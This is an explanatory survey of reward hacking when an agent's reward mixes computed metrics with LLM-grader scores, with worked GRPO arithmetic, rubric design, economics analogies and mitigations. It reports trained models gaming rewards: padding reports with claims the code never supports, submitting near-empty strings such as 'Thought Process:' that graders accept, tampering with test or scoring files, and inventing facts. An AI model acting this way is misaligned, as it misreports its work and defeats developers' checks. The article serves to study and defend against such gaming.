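# Reward hacking when an agent's reward mixes computed metrics with scores from LLM graders

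## How an agent comes to exploit a reward that is part computed, part judged

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it produces and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In work on language models, the model being trained is called the policy, a rule that turns a prompt into a response, and the score is called the reward. For some tasks, fixed code can compute the reward by running a test suite against a program or comparing a final answer with the correct one. Much of the work people want from agents (language models that use tools over many steps) can't be checked this way. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the quality of an answer in medicine or science depends on correctness, completeness, relevance and safety together, and no script measures that. So developers have another language model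 read the work and score it. Researchers call this model a judge, a verifier or a generative reward model. Here, "LLM grader" or "grader" covers all three.

Many training set-ups use a mixed reward, which has at least one analytic component computed by fixed code and at least one judged component scored by a grader. A policy can raise this reward by doing the task better or by writing whatever the grader tends to score highly.

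### A reward of 0.7A + 0.3J

Take an agent that receives a dataset, fits a predictive model to it and writes a report on the findings. Its developer sets the reward at

R = 0.7A + 0.3J

where A is the accuracy of the predictions on held-out data (rows that the agent never saw) and J is the grader's score for the report, both between 0 and 1. The weights look prudent, since more than two thirds of the reward rests on something that prose cannot change.

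Suppose the agent finds a better way to fit the data and its accuracy, A, goes from 0.70 to 0.75. The reward rises by 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. Now suppose it instead leaves the analysis alone and adds a paragraph on data quality that sounds careful but describes nothing the code did. If that raises the grader's score, J, from 0.5 to 0.8, the reward rises by 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, more than two and a half times as much. To gain 0.09 through better analysis, the agent would have to raise A by about 0.13, which is impossible on many datasets.

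Optimisation favours the components that raise the score most easily. The training pressure on a component therefore depends on its weight multiplied by how far the policy can readily move it, and the weights alone are a poor guide to where that pressure falls.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer some evidence that the judged component is easier to raise than the computed one. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on rewards with an added bonus for one surface feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a rigid format. They also tested how often the model could produce each feature when prompted to. It produced the words every time, the blessings in 98.67% of trials, the self-praise in 95% and the format in only 66%. In training, the policy exploited the format bonus most slowly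 once it had started. A model can often already write the features a grader may favour when a prompt asks for them, but it can't gain five points of held-out accuracy that way.

The agent can also exploit the analytic component. If it can open the folder that contains the held-out labels, it can raise A with little effort. A late-2025 background note from NIST, the US standards agency, cites evaluators who caught models modifying tests or scoring code, or finding the answer that the scoring code used as its reference. These exploits require a specific flaw in the set-up, but the agent can influence a grader without one, because every sentence of the report is an input to the grader.

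### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving the goal its designer wanted it to measure, or while harming that goal. The reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can measure directly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as the true value of a response minus its proxy reward. The padded paragraph adds 0.09 to the proxy reward and nothing to the true value, so it moves the two apart by 0.09.

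Definitions of reward hacking differ on how much damage has to occur. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires that the proxy correlate with the true reward under some ordinary base policy, and that optimising the proxy then push the true reward below what that policy earned. Under this definition, padding a report without making it worse would not count as reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues require only that the grader's bias contribute more and more to the score while true quality stays flat or falls. The wider definition suits someone who has to build a reward, because a training run that raises the score without improving the work has wasted its budget.

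A padded report can earn a higher reward than a plain one even when its analysis is worse. Suppose the agent pads its report and its accuracy also falls by 0.05, so that A is 0.65 and J is 0.8. Its reward is 0.695, while an agent with a better analysis and a plain report, at A = 0.75 and J = 0.5, gets 0.675.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also distinguishes reward gaming from reward tampering. In gaming, the agent exploits a reward that scores some bad behaviour highly, as with the padded report. In tampering, it interferes with the process that produces the reward, for instance by overwriting the file that holds the accuracy figure. A better grader can help against gaming but not against tampering, which bypasses the grader.

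### From cleaning robots to rubrics

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) illustrates reward hacking with a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and therefore closes its eyes. The paper links the problem to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It tentatively suggests that a combination of several rewards, such as their average or minimum, might be harder to hack, but notes that some bad behaviours could raise all the rewards together. A weighted sum has a more obvious weakness, because the agent can raise the total by fooling a single component.

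*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom never produces such a reversal, but only because the set of possible policies is small. Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all stochastic policies, two rewards that are not equivalent can avoid a reversal only if one of them is constant. A single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never reach it. Still, the theorem rules out relying on careful design to produce a proxy that is safe under any amount of optimisation.

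How much optimisation is too much was the subject of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They worked with reward models, language models trained on pairs of responses to output a single number for how much people would like a response. Human labels cost too much for the experiment, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the humans, and smaller proxies learned from its labels. As optimisation against a proxy went on, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, the gold score under selection of the best of n samples followed

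gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that vary with the size of the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. Under reinforcement learning the same form held with log d in place of the last d.

Gao and colleagues also worked out that if the proxy's errors were normally distributed noise, independent of the response's quality, the true score would keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly. A fall in the true score therefore requires another kind of error, probably a systematic bias that the policy can learn to trigger.

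Since 2025, much of the work has turned to graders that apply written criteria and to agents with tools. Mahmoud and colleagues separate two faults that earlier accounts treated as one. A grader may mark a criterion as met when stronger graders do not, or the criteria may omit something important, so that even accurate grading favours worse answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues plant a known bias in the grader to see when a policy begins to exploit it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues, more pessimistically, that each fix tends to shift the gaming to some dimension that nobody monitors, and that poor engineering is not the root cause.

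Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled a hole that Gao and colleagues had left, the effect of the amount of data behind the proxy. They found that the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons that the proxy learned from and K is the KL divergence that training allows. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with R² between 97% and 99%. It implies steeply diminishing returns: where data is the limit, doubling the gain means quadrupling log M, which takes a thousand comparisons to a trillion. A prompted grader has no M that anyone could count, so the law does not carry over as it stands. The underlying limit is likely to hold all the same, since a policy cannot extract more true improvement from a grader than the grader has information to give.

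### How a rubric becomes a number

Graders in current training mostly work from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that the grader marks as met or not met. In the version that Mahmoud and colleagues use, criteria with positive weights describe things that the response should do and criteria with negative weights describe things that it should avoid. The rubric score is a weighted fraction:

score = (weights of desirable criteria met + absolute weights of undesirable criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of all absolute weights)

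A rubric for the data-analysis report might give 4 for stating the held-out error, 3 for explaining how the analysis treated missing values, 2 for naming the main limitations, and −1 for a causal claim that the data cannot support. The absolute weights add up to 10. A plain report that states the error and makes no causal claim scores (4 + 1)/10 = 0.5. The padding adds a few sentences saying that missing values received careful attention. A strict grader leaves the score unchanged because these sentences don't explain the treatment. A lenient grader marks the criterion as met because they mention the right topic, which raises the score to (4 + 3 + 1)/10 = 0.8. One wrong mark can therefore account for the whole rise of 0.3 in the running example. Mahmoud and colleagues list such loose topical matching among the recurrent failures of the graders they tested.

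Some systems allow partial credit. The grader in *DR Tulu* (2025), a project that trains agents to write research reports, gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each item. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for developers who train models through its service, recommends smooth scores over pass/fail because they help the optimiser identify which changes matter. Smooth scores also help the policy learn to pad its answers, because padding that only partly fools the grader still earns some credit, which training can then build on.

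Dividing by the total weight also matters. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines the rubric reward as a weighted sum without this division. With that formula, the rubric above would produce scores on a scale of roughly ten points, and a coefficient of 0.3 would no longer mean that the report counts for less than the accuracy.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

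A reward has no effect until a training method turns it into a change in the model. The method in most of the studies here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, often about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO does without it. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores them all, and takes the group's average as the expectation. Each response then gets an advantage:

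advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how much the likelihood changes. In one group of four responses from the data-analysis agent, the mean reward is 0.6625 and the standard deviation is 0.0462.

| Response | A | J | R | Advantage |
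|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.640 | −0.49 |
| Better analysis, plain report | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.675 | +0.27 |
| Same analysis, padded report | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.730 | +1.46 |
| Weaker analysis, plain report | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.605 | −1.25 |

The padded report gets a push 5.4 times as strong as the better analysis does. (As *OR Else* (2026) notes, the estimate depends on which convention for the standard deviation one uses. Dividing by three instead of four when computing the variance shrinks all the advantages here and leaves the ratio at 5.4.)

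The padding also lowers the advantage of the honest response with the better analysis. If the third response had been another plain report with a reward of 0.640, the mean would have been 0.640, the standard deviation 0.0247, and the advantage of the better analysis +1.41. One padded response in the group reduces that advantage to +0.27, though the analysis is just as good, because the padding both raises the mean and widens the spread. The spread of each reward component, as well as its weight, therefore matters in training.

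GRPO with a single score per response gives every token in that response the same advantage, so the padded report's sound code gets the same +1.46 as its empty paragraph. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so training has roughly no net effect on whatever all four responses share. It reinforces what distinguishes the high scorers, which in this group is mostly the padding. Over many prompts, the policy pads more often, until every response in a group is padded. Padding then gives no advantage, and if J is 0.8 for every response, the one with the better analysis returns to +1.41. But nothing removes the padding, and the next phrase that raises J from 0.8 to 0.9 starts the process again.

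The GRPO objective includes a penalty on KL divergence from a reference model, which discourages the policy from moving far from that model. Gao and colleagues tested such a penalty with PPO and found that it worked much like stopping early. For a given divergence, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. They warned that the result might be sensitive to their settings.

### Summing, routing and selecting

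People speak of combining computed and judged scores in three quite different situations.

In the running example, the developer sums the components within one response, so the policy can trade one against the other. This is common in practice. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports. The reward gave a weight of 0.5 to the rubric score, 0.2 to format, 0.2 to citation quality and 0.1 to sufficient use of search tools. Cognition, which trains coding agents, describes environments with conventional tests, rubrics for code quality, and an agent that tries out the finished product in a browser. Many of these environments use all three.

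In OpenAI's fine-tuning service, a developer can write the sum as a line of configuration. The documentation describes a "multigrader", which combines the scores of several graders using a formula that can include ordinary arithmetic and functions such as min and max. OpenAI's worked example uses only computed scores, averaging a fuzzy match on a name and an exact match on an email address. But a grader can be either Python code or a language model that returns a number, and *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, an outside description of the service, confirms that one formula can combine both. A developer could therefore enter the running example almost unchanged. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a training loop that samples several responses per prompt, scores them and updates the model on those rewards. The graders page warns of "grader hacking", which shows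 up as high scores from the model grader and low ones from human experts. OpenAI is now deprecating these graders, while Microsoft documents a multigrader for its own fine-tuning service.

Routing gives different tasks different kinds of reward. In the final training stage described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of how it trained its reasoning model, rule-based checks score answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scores answers to general queries. The paper writes the reward as a sum of a reasoning term, a general term and a language term, but only general queries combine a judged score with computed terms, which cover format and keeping to one language. Mathematics answers get no judged score, so a pleasant tone cannot make up for a wrong proof.

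Routing did not prevent hacking, because all the tasks train the same weights, and the damage can appear on tasks that the grader never scored. When DeepSeek used its reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. The team had already decided against learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it believed they invite hacking at scale. In the final stage, it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

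Selection involves no training. A procedure generates several candidates, scores them and keeps the best. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) treats scoring as useful both as a training reward and as a way to choose among finished attempts. Their summary for Scale Labs, *Agentic Rubrics* (2026), describes choosing among 16 candidate code patches by rubric score, without running tests. With patches from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, this solved 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and beat the alternatives by at least 3.5 points. A grader with exploitable weaknesses can still be a good selector among only 16 ordinary candidates.

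Picking the highest-scoring of the four reports in the table would return the padded one. The model's weights would not change, so its next four reports would contain no more padding than these. Gao and colleagues give the divergence produced by this kind of selection as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.6 for four candidates, 1.8 for sixteen and 5.9 for a thousand. The divergence grows slowly, but the gold score still rose and then fell, as it did under reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence to reach the same point, so divergence alone is not a fair basis for comparing the two methods. They looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, which suggests that a large enough search can exploit a grader without any training.

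## Choosing which parts of the reward to compute and which to have judged

A policy can exploit a grader only on the items the grader scores, so the choice of those items matters. Routing assigns each task as a whole to either code or a grader, and *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, similarly separates short answers from open-ended reports. But a single report can contain both a figure that code can check and an argument that it can't, so it works better to divide the scoring by item than by task.

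### From a rubric to a set of checks

*Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, designs graders for agents that operate office software. People who know the job write a rubric. The developers then write code to score every item that a fixed check can evaluate accurately. An LLM grader scores the rest, and a human expert verifies the inputs it receives. Before using each coded check, the developers run it on deliberately defective work and confirm that the score drops.

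Scale AI's steps would divide the four-item rubric for the data-analysis report, which carries 0.3 of the reward, roughly like this:

| Item | Share of reward | What code does | What the grader does | Defective copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the held-out error | 0.12 | Recomputes the error and compares it with the figure the report gives under that label | Nothing | Change one digit |
| Explains the treatment of missing values | 0.09 | Logs which rows the agent's script dropped or filled in | Compares the explanation with the log | Claim that the script filled in rows it dropped |
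| Names the main limitations | 0.06 | Nothing | Decides whether they apply to this dataset | Substitute limitations that fit any dataset |
| Makes no unsupported causal claim | 0.03 | Nothing | Looks for such a claim | Insert one in cautious wording |

Code now computes 0.82 of the reward, up from 0.7. The padded paragraph, which earned 0.09 by mentioning missing values, now has to match a log of what the script did. The LLM grader still scores the causal item, because checking for a list of causal words would penalise a sentence that disclaims causation and miss a causal claim that uses other words.

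One reason to convert grader items into code checks where possible is that graders are inconsistent. Scale AI's production grader gave three byte-identical copies of one output 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. GRPO would turn those scores into advantages of −1.36, +0.34 and +1.02. These cancel out when the texts are identical, but among reports that differ slightly, the same noise would reinforce whichever small difference happened to coincide with a high score. Converted checks agreed with the grader on 99.5% of the items that the grader had passed. Items that the grader had failed were not included, so the figure doesn't show whether the checks are too lenient on those.

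The expert's check of the grader's inputs is easy to skip, but without it the scores can be badly wrong. When Scale AI gave its grader a financial memo known to be perfect, the memo scored 0.5. The text-extraction software had ignored the charts. The grader still marked the chart items as correct, though it wrote that it couldn't verify them. With a vision model reading the charts, the memo scored 0.98, and the grader also caught a competing model's chart that showed a loss as a gain.

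The strongest argument for testing checks on a defective copy comes from an experiment on 603 checks written by coding models. All of them gave the reference answer full marks. Shi and colleagues then corrupted the most important number in the deliverables for 38 tasks. None of the 38 checks failed the corrupted document, and 25 gave it a perfect score. The other 13 detected the error, but their weighted averages lowered the score by only 0.4% to 10.7%. Scale AI therefore recommends failing any document that gets the headline facts wrong and using finer scores for the rest.

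Code can also be too strict. In one task from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for computer-using agents, an agent that schedules a meeting by a slightly different route gets zero, the same as one that never tried. Checks can also reward the same achievement more than once. For a task that asked for a spreadsheet, a report and slides, the original rubric scored the same figures in all three files, mostly by comparing them with reference files. Scale AI now recomputes the results from the submitted work and merges the repeated criteria.

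Other developers divide the reward differently. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) scores each ability of a report-writing agent separately. It computes recall for retrieval, compares the agent's decision to stop with a reference decision, and has a language model assess the quality of paragraphs. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains data-analysis agents, gives even exact answers to a grader, which can accept equivalent units and number formats. Its one fixed rule is zero reward if the agent submits no final claim. For a plain number, a unit-aware comparison in code seems safer, because persuasive wording can't change the result.

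### Computed scores that reward the wrong thing

A score from fixed code is reproducible, but it can still measure the wrong thing. A researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was inside the requested tags. Compliance with the format rose from 0.438 to 1.000 while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of the loss in accuracy occurred within 20 steps. After that, nearly every response earned full reward, so the advantages vanished and there was no training signal to raise accuracy again.

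The same model did better on a combined reward that weighted accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3. Format compliance rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325. The easier component didn't crowd out the harder one, although the researcher had expected it to. Each result comes from one run, but the collapse under the format-only reward is too large and steady to look like chance.

Accuracy itself depends on the code that finds the answer. A lenient extractor accepted the right number anywhere in the working, and only 70% of the answers it accepted were really the model's final answer. A strict extractor read only the tagged answer. Training on the strict one raised its own accuracy score from 0.100 to 0.270, but format compliance rose from 0.417 to 0.890 in the same run, so much of the apparent gain in mathematics was a gain in tagging. (Parsers cause similar trouble in loops that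 rewrite prompts.)

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* lists three risks for AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models rewrite programs and an evaluator scores the results. All three can arise without an LLM grader. First, the system may raise one sub-score and ignore the others. The remedy is to lower that sub-score's weight over two or three trial runs. Second, the system may break a constraint to raise its total score. If a violation adds 0.2 to the score and the penalty term is 0.1, the violation raises the total for any penalty weight below 2, so Google recommends a much larger weight. Third, the system may find inputs that make the evaluator return a falsely high score, through rounding errors or leaked test data.

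Google Cloud recommends guarding against this last risk by fixing random seeds and checking the winning programs on held-out data. Further checks reject programs that call functions such as eval or exec, run each program twice to see whether its output changes, and flag any that finish in microseconds, since these have probably hard-coded the answer. The scoring code should be in a file that the model can't see. Google Cloud gives no figures for how well these precautions work, but most take little effort. In the running example, they would protect A, the component that looks safest. Agents that cheat on tests or public scores have exploited many of the same weaknesses.

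Penalties for known tricks are another common use of computed components. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models on multiple-choice medical questions with the reward

R = 1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × early-answer penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

The correctness score is +1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 when both are wrong. The definition omits a right answer in the wrong format. The early-answer penalty is for responses that state an answer where the reasoning should be. To detect them, a model measures how close the reasoning text is in meaning to stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". The structure penalty applies when too many words come before the reasoning section.

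The penalties had mixed results. On questions like those in training, they cut Qwen's violation rate from 0.23 to 0.05, and its accuracy rose from 0.34 to 0.40. Llama's violation rate fell from 0.11 to 0.06, but the untrained model's rate was 0.03. On a different set of health questions, Llama's violation rate rose from 0.32 to 0.36 and its accuracy fell from 0.20 to 0.15. The evaluation also measured violations with the same kinds of detector that the penalties used, so a model that still answered early but had learned to phrase the answer differently would have appeared to have stopped.

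Bin Tarek and Beheshti also had two language models, GPT-4o and MedGemma-4B, evaluate answers to 50 questions. These scores were not used in the reward. On accuracy, the two evaluators' scores correlated at 0.62 for Llama trained without the penalties and 0.31 for Llama trained with them. On format, the correlations were −0.19 and 0.02, and on reasoning quality −0.11 and 0.055. Correlations can be near zero when almost every answer gets the same score, so these figures don't prove that the evaluators contradicted each other, but they give no reason to trust either one. Code can check format exactly, so a language model didn't need to judge it. Reasoning quality is harder because it needs a grader, and these two showed no sign of measuring the same thing.

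### Seven flawed checkers and an exact one

In most studies of reward hacking, the true reward is an estimate. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which code could compute it exactly. In this task, a list of rules determines whether an action is allowed or blocked, based on features such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. Code can check all 124,416 possible combinations of feature values and find every minimal sufficient reason, which is a minimal set of features that fixes the decision whatever the others are.

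The trained model, Qwen3-4B, has to explain a decision by citing the features behind it. The exact reward is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of the features in a sufficient reason that the model cites), minus deductions for excessive length or the wrong decision. If three features decide a case and the model cites those three and five others, recall is 1 but precision is 3/8, so the score is 0.55 before any deductions.

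Arunkumar and colleagues then damaged the checker in seven ways and trained against each version for 150 steps, while the exact checker scored every response in the background. Before training, they measured how often each version preferred the worse of two explanations. The model started with a true score of 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

| Checker used as reward | Prefers the worse explanation | True score after training |
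|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks only that the cited features suffice | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
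| LLM grader identifies the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The checker for sufficient reasons can't detect padding, since adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, and the policy learned to cite nearly every feature. In the first run, the checker's own score reached 0.940 on held-out cases while the true score fell to 0.667. Word counts stayed ordinary, so a length limit would not have caught the padding. The checker that looked only at the decision failed because every response soon got the decision right, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no update.

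The worst checkers here were all fixed code, and the LLM grader did no measurable harm. This is weaker evidence for graders than it seems, because the grader only identified which features an explanation cited, and code computed the score from that list. The grader was also used in only one run, and its error rate in the table comes from a different set of cases. It is still worth copying this division of labour, using the grader to extract facts from the prose and code to score them.

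Errors that overrated bad work did more damage than errors that underrated good work. For the same amount of ranking error reaching the updates, checkers that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. This is because a policy can learn to exploit undeserved rewards, while undeserved penalties mostly waste training signal. The sufficiency checker did some damage in all ten repeat runs with other software and models, but the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original run. Nobody has explained the difference, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

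On real access policies, the model that had learned to pad had the highest overall score of any version tested, even though its precision tied for the lowest. The score weights recall heavily, which favours citing everything. For the data-analysis report, an item that rewards mentioning true limitations needs to be paired with one that penalises mentioning false ones.

### What economists know about paying for measurable work

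Economists have studied this problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the example of teachers' pay. Tying pay to test scores may make teachers work harder at teaching basic skills, but it also draws them away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

Their model makes the point precisely. A worker divides effort between two activities, and only the first is measurable. With no noise in the measurement, the best rate of pay for the first activity is

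α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more of each activity, C₁₂ is how much work on one raises the cost of additional work on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the second activity's own cost rises. If both values are 1 and the ratio is 0.6, the best rate is 0.4. If the activities help each other and the ratio is −0.6, it's 1.6. In the extreme case, a home contractor can move hours freely between finishing on time, which the owner can measure, and attention to detail, which the owner can't. If a job without any attention to detail is worthless, the best contract has no bonus for punctuality at all.

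*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) models a firm that can add a supervisor's judgement to an objective measure. The 1993 working version describes Sears, which paid mechanics from the profits on repairs and found that they were misleading customers into unnecessary repairs. The welding company Lincoln Electric paid by the piece, but about half of a typical worker's pay came from a bonus based on managers' judgements of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. When a firm in the model uses the objective measure alone, the best bonus is 1/(1 + v), where v is the variance in how strongly effort moves the measure relative to its effect on real value. If the measure always tracks value, v is 0 and the best bonus is 1. If it responds twice as strongly as it should on half of all days and not at all on the others, v is 1 and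 the best bonus is one half.

Courts can't enforce a subjective bonus, so the firm may refuse to pay it. If the objective measure is good enough, the firm has little to lose by refusing, and the subjective bonus stops working as an incentive. In other circumstances the two support each other, and Baker and colleagues find cases where neither is profitable alone but a combination is.

The central prediction, that effort goes to whatever is rewarded, holds up well for trained models. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies against two learned reward models that were equally accurate but rewarded different things. One gave higher scores to confident detail, and its policies invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. The other gave higher scores to a show of diligence, and its policies left 67% to 98% of plain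 factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Agreement with a user's mistaken suggestion didn't increase under either reward model, because neither gave it a higher score. Neither reward had a computed part, but the result shows why a grader's overall accuracy is a poor guide to which exploit will appear.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the economists' advice to AI, suggesting that it may be right to reward a self-driving car less for speed than one could if rewards for cooperative driving are much less reliable. This is a reason not to shift weight automatically onto whatever code can compute. In the running example, a higher weight on A would reduce the reward gained from padding, but it would also weaken the incentive to write a useful report.

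In some respects a designer is better placed than an employer. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* proposes measuring what a reward pays for each quality, by changing one quality at a time if necessary, and comparing that with what the designer values. Its distortion index is

D = λ(r/w) + (1 − λ)

where r is the reward's weight on a quality, w is its true value and λ is how far the reward, as opposed to the intended goal, drives behaviour. With λ = 0.5, a quality that the reward pays at three times its value has an index of 2, and a quality outside the reward has 0.5. The index predicts over-investment in the first and neglect of the second. No employer can take a manager's judgement apart like this.

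The analogy fails for the fixed wage. Teachers on a salary still teach because most of them care about it to some degree, but a policy on a constant reward gets no advantage and learns nothing, so whatever it does well on unrewarded items has to come from earlier training. A model's abilities also don't always compete for effort as a worker's hours do, since one update can improve several of them at once, as happened in the run that combined accuracy and format. The problem of the broken promise disappears too, because the training code applies every reward automatically. The finding that a good objective measure can undermine a subjective one is therefore no reason to avoid pairing a good test suite with a grader.

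Human contracts also rest on terms that nobody writes down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a person paid only to move boxes will walk around a vase in the way, because law and custom fill the gap. A reward function has no such background, though a language model may have learned some of it from its training data. The supervisor in the economists' model knows the business and watches the work over time, whereas an LLM grader often sees only the finished text, and the policy can submit thousands of versions and get a score for each.

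## Testing an LLM grader before using it as a reward

An LLM grader scores the items that code can't check, so the developer needs to know which kinds of bad work it accepts. Most published tests of graders use questions with known answers, which make a grader's errors easy to spot.

### Graders that accept near-empty answers

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the grader. The grader was given each question and its correct answer, and only had to check whether the policy's response matched. Partway through training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the trained policy was tested on 5,000 new questions, it answered 94% of them with only the words "Thought Process:", and the grader marked about 90% of its responses as correct.

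To see how common the problem was, they tried ten such strings on a range of graders. The strings included a blank space, a colon, "Solution" and "Let's solve this problem step by step." The questions came from five sets, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics and general reasoning. None of the strings answers a question, so every acceptance is a false positive.

| Grader | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one string on one question set | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
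|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |

The last column comes from VerifyBench, a public set of answers with human labels. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 are less than a point apart on it, although one accepts near-empty answers five times as often as the other. A low average acceptance rate can also mislead, because a policy can exploit a grader with a single string that works. General-Verifier, which its developers trained specifically for grading, averages 9.7% but accepts "Thought process:" on 87% of olympiad problems.

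The usual ways of improving a grader didn't reliably help. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models combined few false positives with good agreement with GPT-4o, and the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted more of the strings. Asking the grader to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question from the grader worked much better on mathematics. Qwen2.5-72B's rate on grade-school problems fell from 87.6% to zero, though on one set of general questions it only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large graders solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's, which would explain why hiding the question helps. (They also retrained a grader to resist these strings.)

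Banning the ten strings would not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar in meaning to the strings they already had. GPT-4o accepted one of these phrases, "Let's do this step by step.", as a correct answer to half of the grade-school problems.

### A flaw that the policy did not exploit

A developer can't tell from a list of accepted strings which of them a policy will learn to use. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *From Accuracy to Robustness* when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. Code checked each answer first, and a grader checked only the answers the code rejected, because the code often failed to recognise correct answers in an unusual format.

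One study tested two graders, the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and a version fine-tuned for grading. Fine-tuning raised precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall (the share of correct answers that the grader accepts) from 0.49 to 0.62. But after about 450 training iterations with the fine-tuned grader, the policy's reward rose sharply while its scores from GPT-4o, a reference grader that did not supply reward, kept falling. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol such as "{" or a long run of gibberish.

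With the original model as grader, the policy didn't exploit the grader and ended up better at mathematics. Yet in a static test, the original model accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time, not much less often than the fine-tuned version (29.5%). Huang and colleagues guessed that their policy was too weak to exploit the original model's flaws.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, developed a more precise explanation. Training can reinforce a flawed answer only if the policy produces it and the grader accepts it, so they multiply the two rates and call the product exposure:

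exposure = share of responses that show the pattern × false-positive rate for that pattern

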